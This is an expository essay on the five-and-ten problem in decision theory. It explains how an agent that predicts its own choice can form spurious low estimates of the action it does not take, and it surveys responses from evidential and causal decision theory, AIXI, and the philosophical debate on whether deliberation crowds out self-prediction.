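# Spurious counterfactuals when an agent becomes certain of its own choice

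## The five-and-ten problem and agents that predict their own choice

The five-and-ten problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent (a person, a program, or anything else that picks among actions) should choose. A $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table. The agent may take one of them, cares only about money, and knows what each bill is worth, so it should take the $10. The difficulty is writing an exact procedure that reliably makes this choice when the agent can also reason about itself. Some procedures that look reasonable lead the agent to conclude that taking the $10 would leave it worse off, so it takes the $5.

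Such an agent's mistake comes from predicting its own behaviour, not from misreading the bills. Once it is sure that it will take the $5, it has to work out what would happen if it took the $10, which it is sure it won't do. An *action counterfactual* is an estimate of what would happen if the agent took a given action, including one it won't take. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the two bills as its main illustration of how hard action counterfactuals are to get right.

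### Why the agent needs a value for the bill it leaves behind

A rational agent is usually defined as one that assigns an expected payoff to each action and takes the action *a* with the highest payoff *f*(*a*). For the two bills, *f* should give 10 for taking the ten and 5 for taking the five.

An agent that knows it will get $5 by taking the $5 can't tell whether that is a good choice until it also estimates what it would get by taking the $10. If it then takes the $5, the estimate for the $10 describes something that never happens. So any agent that chooses by comparing actions relies partly on estimates for actions it doesn't take.

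Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, contrasted agents that look for the best action with a "satisficer", which only has to show that its action clears some fixed bar, say $7. A satisficer can take the $10 after proving one true statement about it, without knowing what the $5 would have brought. Realistic agents can rarely find the best action, let alone prove that it is the best, but Fallenstein thought they could still face the problem. An agent that abandons a fallback option only for something it can show to be better is much more modest than a full maximiser, but it still compares an action it takes with one it doesn't. If its fallback is the $10 and it comes to believe that the $10 would bring only $1, it switches to the $5.

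### Agents outside their world and agents inside it

The missing figures cause no trouble in much of decision theory, because the theory puts the agent outside the thing it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant explain this with two characters, one of whom, Alexei, is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pictures, so Alexei can ask what any sequence of presses would produce, including sequences he will never enter. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he isn't in the game, and he can't learn from it which button he is about to press. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised universal agent, is separate from its environment in the same way.

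Emmy, by contrast, is part of the environment she is trying to improve, so her decision is an event in it. If she models that environment well enough, her model will include a prediction of what she does. The part of an agent's beliefs that predicts its own actions is its *self-model*. Alexei does not need a self-model, but Emmy can hardly avoid having one. This makes choosing awkward for her, because she is supposed to compare two actions when only one of them will happen, and she may be able to infer which one from what she knows.

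Readers tend to find the puzzle silly because they consider it from Alexei's position, outside the problem. We can describe the table, put in an agent that takes the $5, see that it does badly, and put in a different agent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this assumes a world already divided into a slot for the agent and everything else, and they think making that division is most of the work. Emmy isn't given the division. She observes only how the world responds to the one choice she makes, so she never sees how its response depends on her choice.

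### Two ways to become certain

There are two quite different routes by which an agent might come to know what it will do.

One way an agent can become certain of its own choice is by reasoning about its own code. Suppose the agent is a deterministic program that knows its source code and the input it is about to receive. Its output then follows by logic alone. Ordinary probability theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth, an idealisation called logical omniscience. So an ideal Bayesian reasoner that knows its own program and input knows its action before it acts, and gives every other action probability zero. No real machine is logically omniscient, but Demski and Garrabrant think the problem remains without the idealisation, since an agent with limited powers of deduction may still work out enough about itself to run into it.

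An agent can also become nearly certain of its own choice through experience, without ever looking at its code. If an agent has faced the two bills 1,000 times and taken the $5 every time, a simple forecaster such as Laplace's rule of succession (which puts the chance of an exception at 1 in *n* + 2 after *n* identical outcomes) gives a probability of 1 in 1,002 that it takes the $10 next. The agent gets more certain with each repetition, but it has a thousand observations of what happens when it takes the $5 and none for the $10. The first obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) is that untaken actions are not observable. The agent in that post learns from repeated choices between a 5 and a 10, and it can settle on the 5 permanently.

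### Conditional expectation

How does an agent with a self-model get a figure for each action? The most common answer uses conditional probability. The probability of an outcome *B* given an action *A* is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of the action:

P(*B* | *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) / P(*A*)

The *conditional expectation* of an action is then the probability-weighted average payoff over the possibilities in which the agent takes that action. To compute it, the agent drops the other possibilities, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and uses them to average the payoffs.

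Suppose two agents both think there is some chance that taking the $10 goes wrong and leaves them with nothing. The first is still largely unsure what it will do, while the second is fairly sure it will take the $5.

| Possibility | Payoff | Probability, undecided agent | Probability, settled agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 and keeps it | $5 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Takes the $10 and keeps it | $10 | 0.54 | 0.002 |
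| Takes the $10 and ends up with nothing | $0 | 0.06 | 0.018 |

The undecided agent assigns probability 0.60 to taking the $10 and 0.54 to taking it and keeping the bill. Given that it takes the $10, its probability of keeping the bill is 0.54 / 0.60, or 90%, so its conditional expectation is $9. This is more than $5, so it takes the $10. The settled agent assigns only 0.02 to taking the $10 and 0.002 to taking it and keeping the bill. Its conditional probability of keeping the bill is therefore 0.002 / 0.02, or 10%, and its conditional expectation is $1, so it takes the $5.

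The settled agent looks well informed by most ordinary standards. It predicted with 98% confidence that it would take the $5 and have $5 afterwards, and it did. Its only error is in how it splits the remaining 2%, and its behaviour never tests that split. If the 2% shrinks to exactly zero, the split is undefined because the formula becomes 0/0.

An agent may divide the 2% so strangely because it is reasoning about itself as well as about the bill. It knows that it is the sort of agent that takes the $5, so if it takes the $10, something has probably gone wrong with it, and an agent that has gone wrong may well drop the money. Inferring a likely cause from an odd action isn't foolish, but it is useless for working out what the $10 bill is worth.

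### How a low estimate protects itself

The example shows a pattern central to the rest of the subject. An agent has a wrongly low estimate of an action's value, so it doesn't take the action and never sees the result that would have shown the estimate to be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant call this the problem of *spurious counterfactuals*, which are wrongly low estimates that persist because they stop the agent from taking the action. The neglected action is *off-path*, meaning that the agent never takes it.

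An overestimate doesn't last in the same way. If the agent believes that the $10 bill will bring it $20, it takes the bill, gets $10, and can revise its estimate. An underestimate can persist because the agent avoids the action that would correct it. This difference depends on the agent being able to learn from the result, and in a choice made only once, it finds out too late. An underestimate does harm when it applies to the best action available. If the agent was going to take the $10 anyway, an absurdly low value for the $5 bill changes nothing.

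In agents that search for proofs, the estimate is provable as well as uncorrected. The agent's refusal to take the $10 makes the statement "if I take the $10, I get $0" true, in the technical sense in which logic counts any "if" statement with a false first half as true. A result called Löb's theorem lets the agent prove that statement before it acts. This is why Demski and Garrabrant regard the error as stable. More thinking won't remove it, because the agent's conclusion is correct by the rules of its logic.

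### Where the problem came from

Most of the early work took place on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. In August 2009, in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), the philosopher and computer scientist Gary Drescher described an agent choosing from a numbered list of actions, each worth its own number. The agent works out that action 7 is worth 7, then considers action 6. Because it knows that it always picks the best action, it concludes that if it picked action 6, that action would have to be worth at least 7, when in fact it is worth 6.

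Drescher argued that an agent has to ignore some of what it knows when it imagines an action it won't take, and that the result depends on which facts it ignores. The agent gets the right value, 6, if it sets aside the fact that it always picks the best action, but gets nonsense if it instead sets aside the value of action 6. Drescher saw rival decision theories as different answers to what the agent should hold fixed.

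The LessWrong wiki entry *5 and 10* gives several informal versions of the problem, one of which is Drescher's puzzle with bills in place of numbers. The agent reasons that it only wants money, so if it chooses the $5, the $5 must be more money than the $10, so it should choose the $5. It overestimates the value of the $5. This version explains a lasting failure less well than later ones do, because once the agent takes the $5, it has only $5, which refutes its reasoning.

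The version of the problem that lasted came from agents that reason by proof. Vladimir Slepnev had proposed an agent that tries to prove, for each of its actions, a statement of the form "if I take this action, my payoff is X", and then takes the action with the highest proved payoff. Such agents were meant to make updateless decision theory (UDT) precise. Slepnev's post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that valid but misleading proofs could lead such an agent to the wrong choice, and gives a worked example. Fallenstein's own note, written around a MIRI workshop in December 2013, refers to "what is called" the 5-and-10 problem, so the name is older than the paper that later work usually cites for it. In 2017 Garrabrant extended the problem from proofs to learned probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant then used it as the opening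 example in their treatment of decision theory, first in a series of illustrated posts in 2018 and then in the 2019 survey.

### What kind of worry this is

Demski and Garrabrant say they discuss agents that know their own actions because the possibility "illustrates something confusing about determining the consequences of actions", not because they expect intelligent machines to run into trouble by inferring what they will do. They point out that the confusion arises even when everything about the world is known and the agent only has to take the larger pile of money. A theory of choice that fails in this case is probably missing something that harder cases won't supply.

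People have no trouble taking the $10, and in the discussion under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), a reader asked what in human decision-making could be hard to formalise here. Demski replied that people can be just as confused as a formal agent about the action they don't take. Someone who knows that they will take the $10, and who seriously tries to imagine taking the $5, may conclude something absurd, such as that they would have to be blind. This does them no harm because the absurd belief is about the worse option. A formal agent can be in the same position with the bills reversed. It takes the $5, knows that it takes the $5, and has an absurd belief about the $10 that it can't overcome.

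Another commenter, Shmi, doubted that there was anything to explain. Shmi argued that an agent that examines its own algorithm and sees that it takes the $10 can stop there, since an agent that took the $5 would be a different agent. Vladimir Nesov asked what happens if the examination returns "$5". The procedure has to specify a response to that result too, before anyone knows which result is real. I think Nesov has the stronger argument, because an agent can read its choice off its algorithm only if the algorithm already has some way of making that choice, and the dispute is about how it makes it.

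A more limited objection does hold up, which is that self-knowledge doesn't by itself cause the failure. Fallenstein's satisficer avoids it, and the LessWrong entry notes that whether an algorithm is vulnerable depends on what it is allowed to deduce about itself. An agent could in principle know a great deal about its own habits and still take the $10, as long as its expectation of taking the $5 can't distort the value it calculates for taking the $10.

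## Conditioning on an action the agent expects not to take

### Zero divided by zero

Suppose an agent is certain that it will take the $5, so that P(takes the $10) = 0. To value the $10, it needs the probability that it ends up with $10 given that it takes the $10 bill. The top line of the formula is the probability that both things happen. Both can't be more probable than one of them alone, so the top line is zero too:

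P(has $10 | takes the $10) = P(has $10 and takes the $10) / P(takes the $10) = 0/0

The conditional probability of every other outcome is also 0/0, whether the agent ends up with nothing or with a million. The conditional expectation is an average weighted by these probabilities, so it is undefined too. An agent that chooses the action with the best conditional expectation has to compare $5 with an undefined expression.

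The probability of both events equals the conditional probability *x* times the probability of the action. When the action has probability 0, this becomes 0 = *x* × 0, which is true for any *x*. The agent's beliefs are therefore equally consistent with a $10 bill that always pays $10 and one that always pays nothing.

The programmer has to decide how the agent handles actions whose expected value is undefined. If the program skips them, an agent certain of taking the $5 takes the $5, because no other action has a defined value. By the same rule, an agent certain of taking the $10 takes the $10, and an agent certain of burning both bills burns them. Each agent predicts its own action correctly, but the payoffs don't affect its choice.

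Textbooks attach a proviso to the formula: it applies only when the condition has a probability above zero. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argued that the formula is therefore not a definition of conditional probability at all, since some conditional probabilities exist where the ratio doesn't. Pick a point at random on a line from 0 to 1. The chance of hitting exactly 1/2 is zero, yet given that the point is 1/2, it certainly lies below 3/4. Hájek would take conditional probability as the basic notion and derive ordinary probabilities from it. An agent built that way could keep a value for the $10 while being sure of the $5, but something still has to supply the number. (One proposal takes it from versions of the agent with a little noise in their choices, as the noise shrinks to zero.)

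### One chance in a million

People often reply that a real agent is never quite certain of its action. As Demski and Garrabrant describe this reply, an AI might know its source code perfectly and still not know its hardware perfectly. Taking the $10 then has a small positive probability, so the agent can condition on it without dividing by zero.

Take an agent that gives itself a one-in-a-million chance of taking the $10. It can imagine this happening in two ways. Either all is normal and it gains $10, or its circuits are damaged and it loses $100. If it thinks 99% of that one-in-a-million sliver is damage, the conditional value of the $10 is

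0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 100 = −98.9

and it takes the $5. If it thinks 99% of the sliver is normal, the value is

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9

and it takes the $10. The probability of the action is the same in both cases. Only the make-up of the sliver differs, and the agent has never had occasion to check it.

A damaged share far below 99% is enough to make the agent prefer the $5. If the share is *q*, the expected value of taking the $10 is 10 − 110*q* dollars, which drops below $5 once *q* passes 1/22, or about 4.5%. The decision can therefore depend on whether the agent gives "damaged, and takes the $10" a probability above or below one in 22 million.

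The agent with the silly valuation predicts its own action better than the agent with the sensible one. Both said they would almost surely take the $5. The first does, but the second takes the $10, to which it had given a probability of one in a million. The second agent will be fine if it corrects its self-model, but a designer who scored agents only on how well they predicted themselves would pick the one that takes the $5 instead of the $10.

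The bad split can also come about without any odd starting belief. How often damage makes the agent take the $10 depends on the hardware. How often the agent takes it in working order depends on its habits, and that figure falls as it becomes surer of them. Hold the chance of "damaged, and takes the $10" at 0.99 in a million and let the other figure shrink:

| Chance of taking the $10 in working order | Share of the sliver that is damage | Conditional value of the $10 |
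|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | $9.99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | $8.92 |
| 1 in 1 million | 50% | −$44.72 |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | −$98.90 |

The agent learns nothing about the $10 bill between the first row and the last. It only gets better at predicting what it does when it is working properly. When the chance that it takes the $10 in working order drops below about one in 48,000, the expected value of taking the $10 falls below $5. If that chance reaches exactly zero, the formula still returns a well-defined −$100, the payoff from a malfunction.

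### The left path and the cosmic ray

Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which you are confident that you almost always take the left path. A cosmic ray, a fast particle from space, might damage your circuits and make you go right. But then you would be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. Going right therefore looks awful, so you go left. They add that if this reasoning is why you always go left, you have gone wrong.

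This inference doesn't depend on anything about the right-hand path, which might be shorter or have a $10 bill lying on it. It goes from the turn back to its likely cause, which is good reasoning for an onlooker. An engineer who sees a reliably left-turning robot veer right should probably call it in for repair. The robot makes the same inference about itself and uses it to decide where to walk, although turning right wouldn't damage anything.

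The belief is also true, which makes it hard to change. If working robots all go left for this reason, only damaged ones ever go right, and the records of a thousand robots would show this. The estimate is accurate for the robots that do turn right, but useless for predicting what a working robot would find if it turned right. More records of the same kind won't reveal the difference. Somebody has to send a working robot to the right, which is the idea behind epsilon-exploration.

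The person who says they would "have to be blind" to take the $5 reasons in the same way. With the same figures as before, they would value the $5 at 0.01 × 5 − 0.99 × 100 = −$98.95. This valuation is no better than the agent's −$98.90 for the $10, and it is harmless only because the $5 was already the worse bill.

So the human's method of reasoning may be no sounder than the agent's. The person started out expecting to take the $10, either by luck or because they were sensible for some other reason. With the same bills, beliefs about damage and decision rule, someone could settle into either of two stable habits, and the rule gives them no way to leave the bad one.

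### Correlations that have no bearing on the choice

Choosing by conditional expectation is usually called evidential decision theory, because the agent treats its own action as evidence. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) raises the 0/0 problem for this theory but treats it as a lesser objection. In the paper's cosmic-ray example, an agent will take the best action only if a cosmic ray hits it. If it did take that action, it would pay a significant sum to be reset, so the theory may count the cost of the reset against the best action and recommend a worse one. The paper attributes this mistake to "spurious correlations", meaning facts about what could actually cause the agent to take an action that have nothing to do with what the action would achieve.

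If they are right, the problem should also appear when the agent is quite unsure of its choice and neither action has a tiny probability. They give an example. An agent with large investments thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher sends a message asking for $100 million if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't.

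Once the message arrives, paying implies that there is no scandal, and refusing implies that there is one. The agent compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million and pays. But paying doesn't affect whether the scandal happened. An agent that pays loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, or $100.2 million on average. An agent that refuses loses $0.6 million on average. The agent can reason its way to paying even when every conditional probability is well defined and it is undecided beforehand.

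*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) gives formulas that show exactly where the correlation enters. In them, *K* stands for the facts the action can't influence. Evidential decision theory weights each possible *K* by P(*K* | *A*), its probability given the action. Causal decision theory, the main rival, weights it by P(*K*). In the bill example, *K* is whether the circuits are damaged, so the causal weighting doesn't depend on how common damage is among the cases where the agent takes the $10. If damaged agents take the $10 half the time, the unconditional probability of damage is about two in a million, and with that weight the $10 is worth about two hundredths of a cent less than $10.

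Causal decision theory doesn't remove the zero here, because in this version of the theory the agent still needs the probability of each result given *K* and the action together. If the agent is certain that it takes the $5 when in working order, then "in working order, and takes the $10" has probability zero. The conditional probability is again 0/0, unless the agent's model of the bills provides a value in some other way.

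### Keeping every probability above zero

Several writers require that the agent never be certain of its choice. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, divides an agent into a system that forms beliefs and a system that decides, and assumes that the first has "imperfect knowledge" of the second, defined as giving every possible decision a probability above zero. Hoang points out that without this assumption, comparing decisions by conditional expectation makes no sense.

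The requirement has a long history in philosophy. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, uses the name Weak Thesis for a similar claim, that someone facing a choice doesn't give any of the options a probability of one or zero. Rabinowicz counts Richard Jeffrey and Isaac Levi among its supporters. Jeffrey's decision theory, in the form he and the mathematician Ethan Bolker gave it, treats "I will pick up the pen" as a proposition like any other, and according to *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* it uses a strictly positive probability measure. The condition that universal agents have a "grain of uncertainty" serves a similar purpose for agents that plan over whole histories.

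A broader principle, regularity, allows probability zero only for contradictions. Hájek notes that it conflicts with the standard way of learning, because an agent that learns a fact by conditioning on it gives that fact probability 1 from then on, and so is no longer regular. An agent can therefore start out regular and still end up giving probability zero to taking the $10, if it reads its own deterministic source code and input, conditions on what it read and works out the consequences. It stays uncertain only if it doubts what it read or doesn't work out all the consequences.

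Hoang's assumption prevents any value from being 0/0, as intended. But both one-in-a-million agents satisfy it, including the one that values a $10 bill at −$98.90, because it sets a minimum probability for the action without constraining what makes up that probability.

Hoang also proves that in some problems an agent that values its options correctly must still expect to choose badly. In one example, a predictor knows exactly how likely the agent thinks it is to open each of two boxes, and puts a prize in the first box to which the agent gives a probability of at most one half. If the agent is 90% sure of opening box 1, the prize goes in box 2. The agent knows all this, so it values the boxes correctly, but it still expects with 90% probability to open the wrong one. With *n* boxes, it must give a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n* to bad decisions. Unlike in the five-and-ten problem, the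 conditional values here are right, but the agent's expected behaviour doesn't follow them. Hoang concludes that making the choice with the best conditional value can't be an algorithm that works everywhere, but is a property that a good algorithm will often have.

Hoang's reason for the assumption raises a concern for the agent choosing between the bills. However carefully the believing system inspects the deciding system, the deciding system may change slightly before it runs. This is a realistic source of doubt, but it means that the small probability left for the unexpected action consists of cases in which something, such as a cosmic ray, has altered the agent since the inspection. If the agent has no other doubt about its choice, it will value the $10 according to what the world is like when its decision system has changed unexpectedly.

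Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, adopt a stronger version of this condition for agents that act many times. They use a hidden state to represent facts about the agent and its surroundings that the agent can't see, and require the next action to have a positive probability in every hidden state, after every history possible in that state. They acknowledge that this makes the agent's model of itself inaccurate, because the agent actually follows a fixed, deterministic policy. They justify the mismatch much as Hoang does, by noting that the environment contains the agent and might modify its algorithm.

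They then assume that the model is otherwise faithful in the ways that matter to the agent, so that they can study planning errors rather than modelling errors. The bad valuation is still possible under this assumption. Suppose the hidden state is whether the agent's circuits are damaged, and an undamaged agent takes the $10 once in a hundred million times. The agent's model can give every action a positive probability in both states, and correctly represent that the circuits are damaged in 99% of the cases where the agent takes the $10. The agent will still keep taking the $5.

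## Agents that assign no probability to their own choice

Giving every action a positive probability doesn't stop the agent's habits from distorting the value of the $10. A more drastic remedy is to leave the choice out of the agent's beliefs. The agent still predicts the outcome of taking each bill but assigns no probability to taking either one, so it never divides by the probability of its own action.

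### How AIXI treats its actions

AIXI works this way. In each turn it sends out an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which is an observation together with a reward. It doesn't know which environment it is dealing with, so it spreads its belief over all computable environments. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write an environment as

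ν(*e* || *a*)

This is the probability that environment ν returns the percepts *e* when the agent takes the actions *a*. Everything to the right of the double bar is an input from outside. The environment defines a probability distribution over percepts for every sequence of actions, but no distribution over the actions.

For a single choice between two genuine bills, ν($5 || take the $5) = 1 and ν($10 || take the $10) = 1. These values can add up to 2 because they are answers to two separate "what if" questions, not probabilities of complete histories. Since the actions have no probabilities, an action that the agent never takes can't lead to 0/0.

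AIXI plans backwards from the last turn. For each possible last action, it averages the reward over the percepts that might follow, and it picks the action with the highest average. It then values the turn before, assuming it will take that best action, and so on back to the present. AIXI assumes its later actions will be the best ones, whereas another agent might predict its own later actions.

AIXI learns only from percepts. After each turn it multiplies the weight of every environment by the probability that environment gave to the percept, given the action, and rescales the weights. Suppose it gives weight 0.9 to an environment where the $10 bill is genuine and 0.1 to one where the bill is worthless, so it values the bill at $9. If a supervisor makes it take the $5 a thousand times, both environments assign the same probability to those payments, so the weights don't change and AIXI still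 values the $10 bill at $9. A forecaster watching the same record would be almost sure that the agent takes the $5, but AIXI has no beliefs about its own choices.

AIXI can still be wrong about the $10 bill. With the two weights reversed, it expects the bill to be worth only $1, so it takes the $5, learns nothing about the $10 and keeps taking the $5. Leaving its choice out of its beliefs protects AIXI from errors that come from a self-model, but not from a bad prior about the bill.

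### Ignoring the action in an agent that predicts itself

A similar protection is available to an agent that does predict its own behaviour. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe agents whose hypotheses are whole universes. A universe λ generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so it has probabilities for both. If *h* is the history so far, *w* is the agent's weight on a universe and ρ is the weighted average of all the universes, then conditioning on an action changes the weights as follows:

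*w*(λ | *h*, *a*) = *w*(λ | *h*) × λ(*a* | *h*) / ρ(*a* | *h*)

Universes that made the action likely gain weight. This step leads an agent that imagines taking the $10 to think its circuits are damaged, because the universes with damaged circuits are the ones in which it takes the $10.

The causal variant skips the step. The agent leaves the weights as they are and averages what each universe predicts after the action:

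ρ(*e* | *h*, do(*a*)) = the sum over all λ of *w*(λ | *h*) × λ(*e* | *h*, *a*)

The notation do(*a*), from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, stands for an action set from outside rather than observed. The agent's beliefs about universes now change only when a percept arrives. As in causal decision theory, damage keeps its small weight while the agent considers the $10, so being sure of taking the $5 no longer lowers the value of the $10.

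Meulemans and colleagues mention this variant but build their own agents on conditioning, partly because the predictive models in current machine learning estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions.

The formula also assumes that λ(*e* | *h*, *a*) exists for every universe and every action. AIXI always has these probabilities because its hypotheses are functions of the action. A universe is only a distribution over histories, so it gives no prediction for an action that the agent never takes in it.

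Wyeth and Hutter show how to convert an environment into a universe, meaning a distribution over histories, and back. Adding probabilities for the agent's actions turns an environment into a universe, and any probabilities work, such as an equal chance for each action. One environment therefore corresponds to many universes, which differ only in how likely the agent is to take each action. The reverse conversion divides by the action probabilities, so they must all be positive, and a universe in which the agent's actions are certain doesn't determine an environment.

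The do(*a*) rule can also return a bad value when no probability is zero. Suppose the agent has a single universe in which damage sometimes strikes just before the choice, instead of separate universes for working and damaged circuits. If 99% of the cases of taking the $10 in that universe involve damage, then λ(*e* | *h*, *a*) already includes damage at that rate. The rule keeps the weights on universes fixed, which makes no difference when there is only one, so the $10 is again valued at −$98.90. The rule works only if the agent's hypotheses separate the facts that the action can't influence from the action itself.

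### Who makes the hole for the agent?

Demski and Garrabrant object that most of the work is in separating the agent from the rest of the world, and this objection applies to both methods. In their version of the five-and-ten problem, the world is a tiny program that runs the agent and pays out whatever the agent picks. Replacing the line that runs the agent with a blank for its output turns this program into a function of the action, which is easy because the programmer labelled the agent.

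A physical world has no such label, so somebody has to decide which event counts as the action, which of its causes to ignore and what to hold fixed. If the world contains a second copy of the agent's program, the blank could replace one copy or both, and the two edits produce different functions. Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent may think it controls both copies or only its own, depending on how it draws the boundary around itself.

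The objection has little force against a chess program, whose designer knows exactly what a move is and can list the legal ones. But the designer makes the cut from outside the program, and the objection concerns how an agent could make it for itself. Demski and Garrabrant consider the answer that counterfactuals are subjective and invented by the agent. They find that this doesn't solve the puzzle, because intelligent agents do something when they decide, and a theory should explain what that is.

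### Does deliberation exclude self-prediction?

Some philosophers also exclude probabilities for an agent's own choice, but for reasons unrelated to 0/0. They hold that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that while you are deciding what to do, you can't or shouldn't have probabilities for what you will do. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, stated the principle that no adequate decision model may contain subjective probabilities for the acts under choice. The model must treat those acts as completely under the decision maker's control.

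Spohn's main argument is that you don't need these probabilities to choose. You only need to know how much you would like the possible results of each act, and how likely each result is given the act. You then pick the act you like most, no matter how probable that act was. Spohn prefers Peter Fishburn's model, which has a separate probability distribution over consequences for each act. This is AIXI's ν(*e* || *a*) for a single choice. Spohn concedes that it is hard to recover so many distributions from a person's preferences alone, and compares it to pulling an elephant out of a hat.

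The other argument concerns bets. A subjective probability should show in the odds at which you would bet, but this breaks down when you bet on your own act. Suppose you can take either bill, and someone offers you bets that you will take the $5:

| You pay | You receive if you take the $5 | Total if you accept and take the $5 | Do you accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $106 | $11 | Yes |
| $1 | $7 | $11 | Yes |
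| 1 cent | $5 | $9.99 | No |

Without a bet you would take the $10, so you accept a bet whenever it brings your total above $10. If your bets showed your probabilities, accepting the first bet would mean your probability of taking the $5 was at least 94%, and refusing the third would mean it was below 0.2%. Your choice to accept or refuse depends only on your net gain, not on the odds.

Spohn also concludes that if you may not have a probability for an act, you may not have one for anything that depends on the act, because the act's probability would follow by arithmetic. Say you think that taking the $10 gives you a 90% chance of going home with $10, and that taking the $5 gives you none. If you also put the overall chance of going home with $10 at 18%, you have implied a 20% chance that you take the $10. AIXI satisfies this requirement too, since it has no probability for a percept until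 someone supplies the action.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, develops the betting argument differently. Suppose someone who prefers the $10 is offered a bet that pays $1 if they take it. They can make sure of winning, so they should pay any price up to $1, which corresponds to a probability of 1. If that really is their probability, they are certain of taking the $10 and no longer regard the $5 as a serious possibility. Their only option is then the best one, so a rule for choosing the best option rules nothing out. Levi avoids this by not assigning probabilities to the options. He claims only that such probabilities would be useless for deciding, not that having them is incoherent.

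Rabinowicz objected that someone might doubt whether they will perform the act after taking the bet, and so hesitate to pay. Levi answered that an act you might fail to perform isn't an option in the sense he means. His argument therefore assumes full control, as AIXI does. It also assumes that the person already prefers the $10, so it explains why that person needn't predict their choice, but not how an agent with no sound value for the $10 could get one.

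### Replies to the thesis

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the inference from an agent's bets to its probabilities. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would lie awake worrying about it and his confidence would drop. Because the bet affects whether he falls asleep, his attitude to it is a poor measure of how confident he was before. A bet on your own choice interferes with that choice in the same way.

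Hájek replies to Levi's other step that being certain you will choose rationally doesn't tell you what you will choose. You may still have to work out which option is rational, and until then the others remain possible for you. He also argues that Spohn's spreading consequence is absurd. If he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, the thesis implies that he should not assign any probability to her worrying. He adds, following the philosopher James Joyce, that a person deciding has better evidence about the choice than any onlooker, since their own will is part of the evidence.

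These replies make it hard to maintain that self-prediction is irrational, but they are weaker against the claim that an agent can choose without it. Hájek answers that claim by pointing to theories that do use probabilities for options, such as Jeffrey's, whose conditional probabilities have the act's probability in the denominator. In the five-and-ten problem, however, that denominator is zero for an act the agent is certain it won't take, so an agent designer has reason to consider theories that don't use these probabilities.

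Hájek also reports a compromise from Huw Price, on which a person deciding may have such probabilities, but they are "muted" and don't guide the decision. An agent that uses do(*a*) works this way. It can use a self-model to forecast its own behavior, but the probability of an action isn't used to calculate that action's value. Liu and Price (2018), in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, argue that much of the dispute is about words such as "intention" and "belief", and that Joyce and the defenders of the thesis largely agree on substance.

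A prediction can also affect what it predicts. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, imagines a box with a red and a green light that takes in a prediction of which light it will flash and then flashes the other. Such a box could be built from a child's kit and be fully deterministic. Yet nobody who must enter their prediction into the box can predict the flash correctly, however much they know, because the prediction is one of its causes. A person told "you will take the $5" can likewise take the $10.

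Ismael then considers the opposite case, a machine that is asked, "What answer are you about to display?" Whatever it displays is true, so the facts don't constrain its answer, and it can pick the one whose effects it prefers. Ismael thinks a decision is a self-fulfilling prediction of this sort. On this view, decisions "feed into prediction, without being constrained by it", so an agent should treat its own decision as a free variable and work out the future by conditioning on it.

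This is an attractive account of why a prior prediction needn't bind the agent. But "I will take the $5" is as self-fulfilling as "I will take the $10", so the agent has to choose between them by what each would bring. Ismael says in a note that the account assumes the agent's links between decisions and other events are accurate. An agent that thinks taking the $10 goes with damaged circuits has an inaccurate link, and would base its choice on that error if it followed Ismael's procedure.

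### What an agent loses by leaving itself out

AIXI's assumption of full control fails when something interferes with the agent's behaviour. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives an example that he credits to Samuel Alexander. A robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site, and in some rooms the radiation flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. A robot that reasons like AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

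Suppose that cleaning the room properly is worth 10, that misbehaving there is worth −20, and that the radiation causes misbehaviour on nine visits out of ten. Going in is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −17 on average. But AIXI values the visit by the best actions it could take inside, so it assigns the visit a value of 10. If its record shows that it drove into a wall and then felt a bump, this confirms what it already believed about walls. It concludes that driving into walls is bad and plans not to do it. Its beliefs cannot represent "in this room, I drive into walls", because that is a prediction of its own action.

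The robot's mistake is the reverse of the one about the $10 bill. It overestimates an action and takes it repeatedly, but never corrects the estimate, because the error is about itself and its beliefs cover only the environment. An agent with a joint model of its actions and percepts could learn to stay out. Wyeth and Hutter also propose a modified version, "hardened AIXI", which recalculates at every step what it had really chosen to do. It can then attribute the gap between its choice and its behaviour to the environment.

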